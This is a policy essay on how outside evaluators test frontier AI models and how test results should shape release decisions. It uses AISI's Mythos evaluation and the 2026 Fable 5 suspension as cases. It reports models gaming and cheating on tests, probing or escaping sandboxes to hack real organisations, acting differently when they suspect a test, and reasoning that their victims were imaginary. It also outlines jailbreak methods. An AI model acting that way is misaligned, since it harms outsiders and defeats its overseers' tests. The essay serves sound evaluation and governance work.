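Most academics and independent security researchers will never sign an access agreement, so they test models after release through ordinary accounts. They often find problems that earlier testers missed. For example, outside researchers have found that some models' safeguards were easier to defeat in less widely spoken languages.

The developer's terms of service may forbid testing a model's safeguards, because a researcher doing so sends the same requests as a criminal trying to defeat them. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or a chance to appeal. Some researchers had therefore chosen less sensitive subjects or shared their findings only with people they knew. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors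 and their colleagues, so it shows that the problem existed but not how common it was.

Longpre and colleagues propose two protections. A legal safe harbour would commit the company not to take legal action against researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect these researchers' accounts from suspension. Many companies already run programmes that give chosen researchers access, but a company can use these to favour people who share its views.

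One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggest that universities or non-profits could vet applicants, so that the company doesn't choose its own critics or have to trust every applicant. Another option is a transparent appeals process for researchers whose accounts the company has suspended.

A company's promise does not bind prosecutors. The US Department of Justice has said that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research, but it defines that research as work on security flaws, so the policy may not protect someone studying, for example, whether a model gives dangerous medical advice. A legislature could extend the protection to safety research in general, on condition that researchers avoid harming real people and report serious flaws to the developer first.

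### Models that escape the agreements

Once developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, outside evaluators have the deepest technical access possible. The American center, for example, has tested models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But after publication, the developer can no longer recall the model or add a safeguard that users cannot remove. Testing before release therefore matters more for these models than for those a company keeps on its own servers.

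The American framework, by contrast, excludes open models and expressly places no restrictions on them after release, Axios reports. Many companies with less advanced systems also seem likely to fall outside it. Excluding open models spares small developers and academics a burden they could hardly manage, but a law could do the same by exempting models below a certain level of ability, whether open or closed.

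Another gap is that a promise of access "before release" does not cover a model the developer plans to use only internally, even if thousands of employees use it to write code or run experiments. Developers have sometimes shared unreleased models with the American center for testing, but the public terms do not require them to. An agreement or a statute can close this gap by basing the deadline for access on the model's first use outside the team that built it.

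Agreements also cover only the companies that sign them. Meta was not among the five developers with announced American agreements in May 2026. A testing body should publish a list of its agreements so that legislators can see which leading developers have not signed one.

### Signs of inadequate access

Regulators can detect poor access if every evaluation report includes a short record of the terms of access. Casper and colleagues argue that nobody can interpret an audit properly without knowing what access the auditors had. The record should give the date the evaluators first had a working model, the exact version, which safeguards were on, any requests the developer refused, and any changes to the report that the developer demanded.

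Late delivery is the easiest fault to see. A developer may announce 20 days of access and then spend six of them fixing accounts or answering basic questions. Charnock and colleagues find that evaluators with three weeks or less can often identify only obvious weaknesses. The access period should start when the evaluators can run their tests, and it should exclude days lost to the developer's faults.

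A version change is harder to notice, because a model can keep the same name after more training. The developer should give each version a fixed identifier and describe what changed between the tested version and the released version. Evaluators can then run the same small set of tasks on both. If the scores differ by more than chance would explain, the earlier results may not apply to the released version.

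Outsiders may not learn that a developer vetoed publication unless the evaluator can disclose it. An agreement should always allow the evaluator to state that it tested the model, what access it had and whether the developer blocked any findings. It should also allow the evaluator to disclose that the developer refused access to a version without safeguards or to internal records. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) explains that auditors below a minimum level of access can offer only "limited assurance". Such an evaluator should report which tests it could not run, and the developer should not cite the report as evidence on the risks those tests would have examined.

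## Carrying out the tests

Evaluators who get a working model before release have limited time to learn what it can do, how well its safeguards hold and how it behaves when working alone. The American framework allows up to 30 days, and the EU code's 20 business days are nearly as long. Either period is enough for a thorough review if the evaluators know beforehand what they want to find out.

### A 30-day review

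Several steps can overlap, because computers can run automated tests overnight while specialists attack the safeguards.

| Days | Step | What the evaluators should have at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Before day 1 | Agree the questions and thresholds | A written list of questions, each with the result that would count as serious |
| 1–2 | Verify the version | Evidence that they have the right model, with the right safeguards on or off |
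| 3–12 | Test abilities | Scores on dangerous tasks, with full logs |
| 8–17 | Test the safeguards | A list of ways around them and the effort each one took |
| 10–19 | Study behaviour | Cases in which the model broke rules or hid what it had done |
| 20–23 | Let the developer respond | Corrections, objections and planned fixes |
| 24–25 | Report | A full report for the developer's board committee and the regulator |
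| 26–30 | Retest | Results for the version the developer intends to release |

The international network of government institutes completed joint guidance for outside evaluators in July 2026. The guidance starts with defining the purpose of a test, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In a companion article, the French institute advises evaluators to work out which decision the test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change the next step. "Is the model good at hacking?" is a poor question by that standard, because it doesn't specify which result would count as a yes. "Can the model take over a small company's network without human help in at least one of ten attempts?" is better. The evaluator and the developer should write down the thresholds before anyone sees a score, because a developer disappointed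 by the result is likely to argue that they should have been higher.

Evaluators verify the model's version early, because testing the wrong one can ruin the whole review. They compare the model's identifier with the one in the access agreement, then run a few tasks for which the developer has already supplied scores. They also send some requests that the safeguards should block. If the model refuses these when its safeguards are supposed to be off, someone has sent the wrong version or set it up incorrectly.

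*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success in an ability test proves the model can do at least that much. A failure, however, may only mean that a tool crashed, the instructions were unclear or the token budget was too small. Evaluators should read the logs of failed runs, repair broken tasks and try better instructions before concluding that a model lacks an ability. Tests that need human experts, such as biologists, should start in the first week because they take longest.

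Evaluators test the safeguards by trying to get dangerous help from the version of the model that customers will receive. The Star describes an AISI team that tried to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. The chatbot refused at first, so the team used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. In February 2026, AISI published an automated technique that produces "universal jailbreaks", tricks that work on many different requests, against the best-defended systems. Almost any safeguard will fail eventually, so the report should state how much time and skill each attack took. A safeguard that withstands six hours of expert work will still stop most casual users, unless someone posts a way around it that anyone can copy. Evaluators should tell the developer about serious flaws the day they find them.

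Evaluators study a model's behaviour by giving it long tasks in which it could get ahead by breaking a rule, then checking what it did. For example, AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The comparison makes the finding useful, since a rate of bad behaviour in one artificial scenario means little alone.

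Four days is enough time for the developer to correct factual errors, dispute the methods and begin repairs. The developer may need longer to comment on the public version, but it can do that after the decision-makers have received the full report. In another companion article, the Canadian institute argues that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their aims and methods, while withholding details that would help an attacker or spoil the test for later use.

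The last five days are for repeating the most important tests on the version the developer plans to release. Evaluators should rerun each test that exposed a serious flaw, and some that the model passed, because fixing one flaw can introduce another. If the release version arrives on day 29, the report can cover only the earlier version. A major change after launch, such as a new set of tools, should lead to a shorter review of the same kind.

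### When there is only a week

Evaluators often get much less than 30 days, as AISI and Apollo Research did with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A team with seven days could spend the first day verifying the model version, the next three running automated ability tests in the two or three most dangerous fields, two attacking the safeguards in those fields, and the last writing the report. The French institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where they give a signal, which suits a short review.

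| What a one-week review drops | What remains unknown |
|---|---|
| Long runs and studies with human experts | How much the model can do with more time or a skilled user |
| Most attacks on the safeguards | How long a determined attacker would need |
| The study of behaviour | Whether the model breaks rules or conceals its actions on long tasks |
| The developer's full response | Whether an alarming result comes from a fault in the test |
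| The retest | Whether repairs work, and whether the released version behaves like the tested one |

An alarming result can be conclusive even when testing is cut short. If the model takes over a simulated network on day 3, and the logs show no fault in the test, another three weeks of testing aren't needed to establish that it can. A reassuring result after a week is much weaker evidence, so evaluators should list the dropped tests on the first page of the report. Otherwise a busy launch committee may read "we found no evidence of deception" without realizing that the evaluators never looked for any.

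### AISI's evaluation of Mythos

AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview is one of the best-known tests by a government body. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements with the main developers, according to the Australian newspaper Shepparton News. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and AISI published its findings six days later. AISI did not state in its post when its access began, so outsiders cannot tell how long the testing took.

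AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. One is capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data, the "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each task tests a particular skill, whereas a real attack combines dozens of steps across many computers.

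AISI therefore also used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the model has to carry out a whole attack. One range, called The Last Ones, imitates a company's network and takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to controlling all of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, doing so in three of ten attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

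The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, which is enough to prove that it can do this, but not to measure how reliably. That result is consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The model also had not reached its limit, since its performance was still improving when it ran out of its 100 million tokens.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates industrial control systems. Mythos Preview failed there because it got stuck in the ordinary office computers and never reached the industrial equipment. AISI therefore rightly declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

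The ranges were also easier than many real targets. They had no defenders watching the network, lacked common security tools, and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks after gaining access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. It planned to build ranges with active defenders.

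Some sceptics thought Mythos was overhyped. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that they pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos on a range of hacking tests and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. AISI's results partly support them, because GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks. But whether a launch causes a catastrophe also depends on safeguards, defenders and what attackers choose to do, which ability tests don't measure.

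### Flaws found and fixed

AISI has a strong record of finding flaws. The Star reports that AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say it has found dozens of vulnerabilities, a figure they take from the annual report of AISI's parent department. The department has an interest in presenting the institute well, but the figure is credible because developers have confirmed some of the flaws. OpenAI, for instance, changed its products and filters after AISI tested GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent in 2025.

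There is less evidence about repairs. "Dozens" is the number of flaws found, and it does not show how many the developers fixed, how long the fixes took or whether they withstood a second attack. The flaws in every model suggest that developers' own tests regularly miss some and that repairing one model does not make the next one secure.

A testing body could keep a register of serious flaws, recording when it reported each one, when the developer claimed to have fixed it and the result of a retest. It could publish the totals every six months, without describing the flaws, so that legislators would know whether the tests were making models safer.

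### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators increasingly face the problem that a test may not show how an AI model usually behaves. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model that can deceive people and recognise a test may appear harmless during the evaluation and behave differently in use. Apollo Research also expects more capable models to be better at hiding this difference.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of the runs in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* says that Anthropic had reported a figure of about 29% for Mythos Preview on its main set of behaviour tests. The two figures come from different tests, so they do not measure how much models' awareness of being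 tested has grown. In Mythos Preview, this awareness was most common in scenarios such as those about resisting shutdown, where evaluators most need an honest answer.

Test environments contain many clues about who is running the test. In April 2026, AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an isolated environment for running tests. Despite AISI's countermeasures, the agent worked out the institute's name, inferred who was operating the agent and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

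A model can suspect it is being tested and still behave as it normally would, so evaluators need to know whether the suspicion changes its choices. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 and linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts. In the blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little indication of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

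Testers can estimate the effect by running the same task with and without a hint that it is a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into taking a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The same line had almost no effect on the previous model, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The result is tentative, because peralice spent only a couple of days on the work and used a single task for the comparison. The method may also understate the effect, because a model may recognise some tests without a hint.

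Evaluators should routinely make this comparison when they study behaviour. Without it, they can end up arguing over what a good result means. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in one set of tests because training had improved them or because they had recognised the test.

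A developer may also use test awareness to excuse a bad result, arguing that the model knew its victims were imaginary. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be wary of that defence. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when researchers asked it directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators still treat such behaviour as important evidence. But a good result deserves less weight if the model suspected it was being tested.

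### Models that cheat

AISI's July 2026 study found that models also spoil tests by cheating. It counted as cheating any shortcut to the goal that was outside the task's scope or broke its explicit rules. AISI ran five models 475 times each on hacking tasks, and all five cheated. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) gives the rates as 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. Some models searched the web for answers, and others got around the limits of the sandbox or probed the software that ran the test.

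Asking the model afterwards whether it did anything wrong is a poor check, because the models called their actions wrong less than half the time. Evaluators have to read the logs, or use software to pick out the suspicious ones and read those.

Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 hacking tasks, but finds 14 of those answers online. It solved only 36 by its own skill, and the evaluators should repeat the other 14 without access to the answers. They should also keep the runs in which it cheated and report them in the findings on behaviour, because a model that gets around a sandbox has shown both hacking skill and a willingness to break rules.

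### Changes made after testing

The Mythos evaluation also went out of date quickly. In May, a month after publishing its first results, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* notes that no model had previously completed all of AISI's simulated attacks.

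The rise from three successes to six on The Last Ones could be luck. With so few attempts, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time even if the two versions were equally good. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because it proves the newer version could do something AISI had not seen any model do. *Cyber Lack of Security and AI Governance*, a commentary on the new results, noted the substantial gap between the early version AISI first reviewed and the final one. Anyone who relied on the April report in late May would have underestimated the model.

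Safeguards can change even faster. For example, Anthropic altered one of Fable 5's safeguards two days after launch. So the developer should keep telling the evaluator about changes after release.

### When tests endanger other people

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators often switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools. In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations outside the test. Its investigation found no resulting real-world harm, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, as was standard in its hacking tests, but had no system designed to monitor the test as it ran.

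AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. It then tightened internet access, added real-time monitoring and changed how it designs its tests, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cybersecurity agency. By 1 October it was able to resume most testing, as AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains.

Private evaluators have had similar problems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to other organisations' systems during hacking tests. One outside partner had built all four tests. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases,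 from January 2026. The company did not find it until August, and could not have found it then if the logs had been deleted after a few months.

### The evaluator's duties

An evaluator has a duty to protect people who never agreed to take part in its tests, so it must assume that a capable model may act outside its task and must limit in advance what the model could reach. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, from November 2026, gives a reasonable minimum standard for high-risk tests. Evaluators should work out how an agent could misuse its tools, give it as few permissions as possible, and use passwords and keys that expire quickly. They should also practise an emergency shutdown and have people ready to carry it out. The guidance warns against relying only on instructions to the model or on its built-in safeguards.

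Institutions have to monitor models during the test as well as afterwards. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, calling for "real-time oversight" and plans for responding to the unexpected.

These controls make tests less realistic, since a real attacker has internet access. Evaluators can restore much of the realism by letting agents download software from an approved list and giving them copies of public websites inside the sandbox. A named official should approve the few tests that need the open internet, and someone should watch them throughout.

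It is less clear who should pay if a test causes harm. An English court would ask whether the evaluator had taken reasonable care to avoid foreseeable harm. Out-Law, the news service of the law firm Pinsent Masons, reports that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what not to do on the internet. AISI says the need for such instructions had not previously been clear. After the incidents of 2026, another evaluator would find it hard to argue that it could not have foreseen the danger.

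Even a careless evaluator might owe hacking victims little compensation. Their losses are often purely financial, with no injury or property damage, and English courts seldom compensate such losses in negligence cases. In 2007, foot-and-mouth virus escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in southern England. Farmers whose animals never caught the disease lost money because they could not move their livestock, but the High Court rejected their claims against the laboratories.

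A law on AI testing could avoid that outcome by making the evaluator pay for harm its tests cause to outsiders, whether or not they can prove carelessness. Because non-profits such as METR might then abandon the riskiest and most useful tests, the law could cap the evaluator's liability at a sum it can insure and have the state pay the rest if the evaluator met the security standard. The evaluator should be able to recover what it paid from a developer that concealed a known danger in the model. A government institute would pay from public funds under the same rules.

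Evaluators also need oversight. AISI detected and investigated its own incident, published an unusually frank report, and planned an independent review by METR. But a less careful institute could have kept quiet, and METR has no authority over AISI. In the Pirbright case, the agriculture department had licensed the laboratories while also paying for research at one of them. An official review recommended that a separate regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, take over the inspections, and the government agreed. AISI's parent department is in a similar position because it funds the institute and benefits from its reputation.

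The AI regulator should therefore set the security standard and inspect every evaluator that runs high-risk tests, including the government's own. It will need technical help from an agency such as the NCSC, but the people who helped AISI design its new controls should not inspect them. The investigator of serious AI incidents should examine accidents at evaluators as well as at developers. The regulator's inspectors should be able to stop a dangerous test without asking the officials who need the report, because a regulator waiting for test results a week before a launch may be reluctant to shut down the laboratory producing them.

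## From test results to a release decision

Suppose that shortly before launch, evaluators discover a trick that gets a new model to write working attack code in four attempts out of ten. Reporting a dangerous flaw does not by itself oblige anyone to act, so whether the launch goes ahead depends on who has promised to act on such a result, or who can force the developer to.

The quickest route from a test result to a release decision is the developer's own safety policy. If the result crosses a threshold in the policy, the company can stop the launch within hours without asking anyone. But the company also interprets the threshold and can rewrite it.

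A contract can make the developer accountable to another party. A cloud platform, for example, could refuse to offer any model with an unrepaired flaw above an agreed severity, and the developer would lose sales from the first day. Only the two parties could enforce that term, and they might both prefer to waive it before a profitable launch.

Evaluators can also advise a regulator, who does not profit from the launch but may not read the report unless the law requires a reply. A legal order is the strongest route because it binds the developer even if the developer disagrees. For the same reason, an official who issues one on weak evidence can quickly do a great deal of damage.

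### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, "High" and "Critical." The company does not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it. When OpenAI placed Astra in the Critical category for cybersecurity, it explained that a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

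The advisory group that makes recommendations to OpenAI's leadership works from two reports, one on what a model can do and another on how well its safeguards work. According to OpenAI, the group uses these reports to estimate the remaining risk. How much risk reduction is enough is still a matter of judgement.

In November 2026, OpenAI described how a model moves from research to use by staff and then to customers. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that a safety review must assess both the model and its safeguards before each move. If the evidence falls short, OpenAI may stop training or hold back the release. The move to staff use is a large step because the model can then reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. The advisory group may check the decision at each stage, but the word "may" leaves it unclear which decisions the group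 will see.

OpenAI also wants to build safety cases, which *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, its paper from September, defines as structured, evidence-based arguments about risk, of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use. An ordinary threshold requires testers to find something wrong, whereas a safety case requires the developer to argue that the model is safe enough, perhaps because filters stop most attacks and monitoring catches the rest. If testers then get past the filter in four attempts out of ten, that argument fails until the developer repairs the filter or finds another reason to think the model is safe. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aircraft.

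An incident in September shows how long even an internal decision can take. A model in training used a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours before anyone stopped it, 日本時事新聞 reports. A new control system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the company still needs someone on duty who is authorised to give that order and knows when to give it.

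OpenAI can also change its thresholds. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework after Astra had come close to the Critical threshold. OpenAI was tightening its rules in this case, and it accepted about 20% in computing overhead for the new monitoring. But it could also loosen its rules as a model approaches a threshold.

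### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's assessment of a model's risks is adequate and what that means for releasing the model. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors.

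The board and the Trust must approve the assessment themselves if it relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that a model adds little danger because competitors' models are already dangerous. This exception is sensible because, in an industry where every company takes risks, that argument could justify almost any release.

Anthropic publishes full risk reports every three to six months rather than with each model, although a significantly more capable model gets its own analysis. The policy requires an outside review only if a report leaves out important information and covers a model that could replace all of the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* calls this level of ability a very high bar. In April, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request a review.

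Reviewers may receive the report up to a week after the board does, and then have 30 days to comment. By that time the two executives have already made their decision. Anthropic says it is working to have outside reviews finished before the board's own. It also recommends that third parties determine whether all developers' safety arguments are good enough. No American institution had that job in June 2026, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about a model already on the market.

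### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched on 9 June, the US government, AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). They found no universal jailbreak, but Anthropic warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks would probably work.

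Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and sells its models through its cloud platform, soon found one. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit it. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about the discovery. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits ‘partly’ due to suspicions over Chinese access* (2026) describes a series of White House meetings on Friday 12 June that involved President Trump and his chief of staff.

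Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 that afternoon. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the letter barred only foreign nationals. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone.

Access came back in stages. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the dates:

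- **26 June:** the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.
- **30 June:** the government lifted the export controls.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds to follow as soon as possible.

Users of Fable 5 had been without it for 19 days. Foreign partners that had lost access to Mythos 5 waited longer, while Anthropic and the government discussed which of them could have it back.

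### Two accounts of the bypass

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account in a post on X. He said officials had told Anthropic about the bypass, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not consider it serious and refused to fix it (Albergotti, 2026, *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Sacks said the government had asked the company to either fix the flaw or withdraw the model. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* (Bracy) reports that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours".

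Anthropic said that the letter contained no details of the government's concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. It described the trick as asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. When Anthropic gave other models the same task, several weaker ones found the same flaws. All eight that it tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write code to exploit the flaw in question.

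On the public evidence, Anthropic's view of the flaw's severity is the more convincing. Anthropic ran the comparison itself, and it had a reason to play the problem down because it had filed to sell shares to the public earlier that month. But other people could repeat the comparison, and the government has not published a result that contradicts it. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told the Washington Examiner that the prompts produced material for finding flaws and test scripts that someone could turn into attack code. Her description is consistent with both accounts because it does not establish whether weaker models could do the same.

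Sacks' other complaint, that the company refused to act, could be fair even if the flaw was minor. Anthropic did eventually train a new filter, which it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which is a real drawback but a far smaller one than turning the model off. Anthropic also says that researchers at the US testing center examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

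The flaw does not easily explain the form of the order. An American criminal could have used the trick as easily as a foreign one, and Mythos 5 already had fewer safeguards to get around. An unnamed source gave Albergotti another explanation, that officials suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. This would explain both points, but it rests on one person's word, and Anthropic said officials never raised it in their discussions of the bypass and the export controls.

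### Legal questions

The government has not published the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the most likely basis is a 2018 export control law, which lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company that it needs a licence for activities that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about sales of computer chips to particular customers in China. A letter that covers every foreigner, including those living in the United States, is unprecedented.

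It is doubtful whether finding ordinary software flaws falls under a power aimed at weapons of mass destruction. It is also unclear whether a foreign customer who sends questions to a model on an American server receives an export, since the model itself never leaves the server. The 2018 law exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for court review of agency decisions, leaving a company few arguments beyond constitutional ones. Anthropic complied and negotiated, and the controls ended before a court could settle these points.

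Anthropic did not dispute that the government should be able to stop an unsafe release, but it asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Based on what was made public, the June order met none of those conditions, though officials may have known more than they disclosed.

### Duties without a holder

Early access worked best of the five duties in this case, although it depended on Anthropic's consent. Testing also took place, but nobody was responsible for deciding in advance which kinds of bypass the tests had to rule out. Officials then treated a narrow bypass of the kind Anthropic had predicted as grounds for restricting the model.

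No one had the job of passing on findings, and Amazon's report reached the White House through a chief executive's contacts with cabinet members. The published accounts of that Friday describe calls and meetings between officials and executives. They do not mention the testing center trying the trick on other models before the letter went out, a comparison that might have taken a day.

The Commerce Department made a decision but did not give Anthropic or the public its detailed reasons. No one outside the company was clearly responsible for checking the model after release, either. Amazon had its own reasons to look for flaws in a model it sells, but a government cannot count on every developer having such a partner.

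In Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026), a lawyer says the episode could discourage developers from volunteering for government tests, and asks why a company would cooperate if it thought the government acted on inaccurate results. The concern is reasonable, but the result in this case came from Amazon. If Anthropic had turned away the government's testers, it would have been just as exposed, and fewer people in government would have known how its safeguards worked.

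### Who chooses the customers

The suspension also gave the White House influence over who receives new models. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that when the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Four weeks earlier, the president's executive order on AI had ruled out mandatory approval of models.

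On 17 July, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the most restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) explains that this covered Anthropic's Project Glasswing, through which vetted partners use Mythos for defence, and OpenAI's similar programme, Daybreak. The companies had previously chosen these partners themselves. The White House maintained that participation was "voluntary".

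Both descriptions may be accurate. The government has no general system for licensing releases, so formally a company can add a partner without permission. In practice, few companies would do so over an official's objection after what happened to Anthropic in June. Anthropic's post of 30 June partly supports CNBC's sources, since it describes the government approving the return of Mythos 5 and the company coordinating with officials on further partners.

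The government may have good reasons to keep a powerful hacking model away from some organisations. But a security firm that is denied access cannot find out whether Anthropic or an official turned it down, and cannot respond to concerns it hasn't been told about. Choosing who may use a model is a release decision, even if the government calls it advice. The officials involved should publish their criteria, identify who made each refusal and give the applicant reasons.

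### A procedure for deciding

A sound procedure starts with a threshold that everyone knows before the test results arrive. After the suspension, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The proposed scale has four criteria: how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it.

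The June proposal did not specify how a regulator should combine those scores, and the method matters a great deal. Suppose each criterion is scored from 0 to 3. A simple, well-known trick that gives attackers nothing new might score 0, 1, 3 and 3. An obscure technique that takes experts weeks to use but enables many new kinds of attack might score 3, 3, 1 and 0. Both total 7, though only the obscure technique could justify restricting a model. Under a better rule, the regulator would first consider what a technique adds to attackers' abilities, and would not restrict the model if it adds nothing, however easy the technique is to find.

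The law should also name the person who makes the release decision, normally the head of the AI regulator, with a deputy for nights and weekends. Intelligence agencies and other departments can advise, but a developer should never have to guess which cabinet member it needs to convince.

Before a launch, the deadline can follow the 30-day review. The developer would send the regulator its decision and reasons, along with the results of the final retest. The launch could go ahead unless the regulator objected within three working days. After a launch, a report of a serious problem needs an answer sooner. A testing institute could spend the first 24 hours reproducing the problem and checking whether rival models have it too, unless an attack was already under way.

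Most findings call for something milder than withdrawal. The time limits below are only a starting point:

| Finding | Measure | Time limit | Notice to deployers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trick that adds nothing to what other available models can do | The developer records it and repairs it in a routine update | 30 days | With the update |
| A narrow trick that exposes one dangerous ability other models lack | The regulator orders a repair and a stricter filter in the meantime | Filter in 24 hours, repair in 14 days | The same day, with the kinds of request the filter may refuse |
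| A trick that opens up many dangerous abilities | The developer limits the model to vetted customers or turns off the affected functions | 72 hours, then renewal only with fresh reasons | At once, with who keeps access and when the next decision is due |
| Attackers are causing serious harm and no filter stops them | The developer suspends the model for everyone | Seven days, then renewal only with fresh reasons | At once, with a substitute and daily updates |

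The regulator should give the developer full written reasons with every order and, within a week, publish a version without the technical details. Writing the reasons would also help the regulator, because an official who has to explain why a trick is dangerous will soon ask whether anyone has tried it on another model.

If the developer appeals, a judge with security clearance, assisted by an independent technical adviser, could hold a first hearing within 72 hours and a full one within two weeks. The order should stay in force unless the judge suspends it, since some dangers will be real. Companies whose work depends on the model should be able to submit evidence of what the order is costing them.

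Officials cannot foresee every danger, so the law should let the regulator depart from the published thresholds in an emergency. The regulator would have to explain the departure in its written reasons, and the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the regulator could justify it by then.

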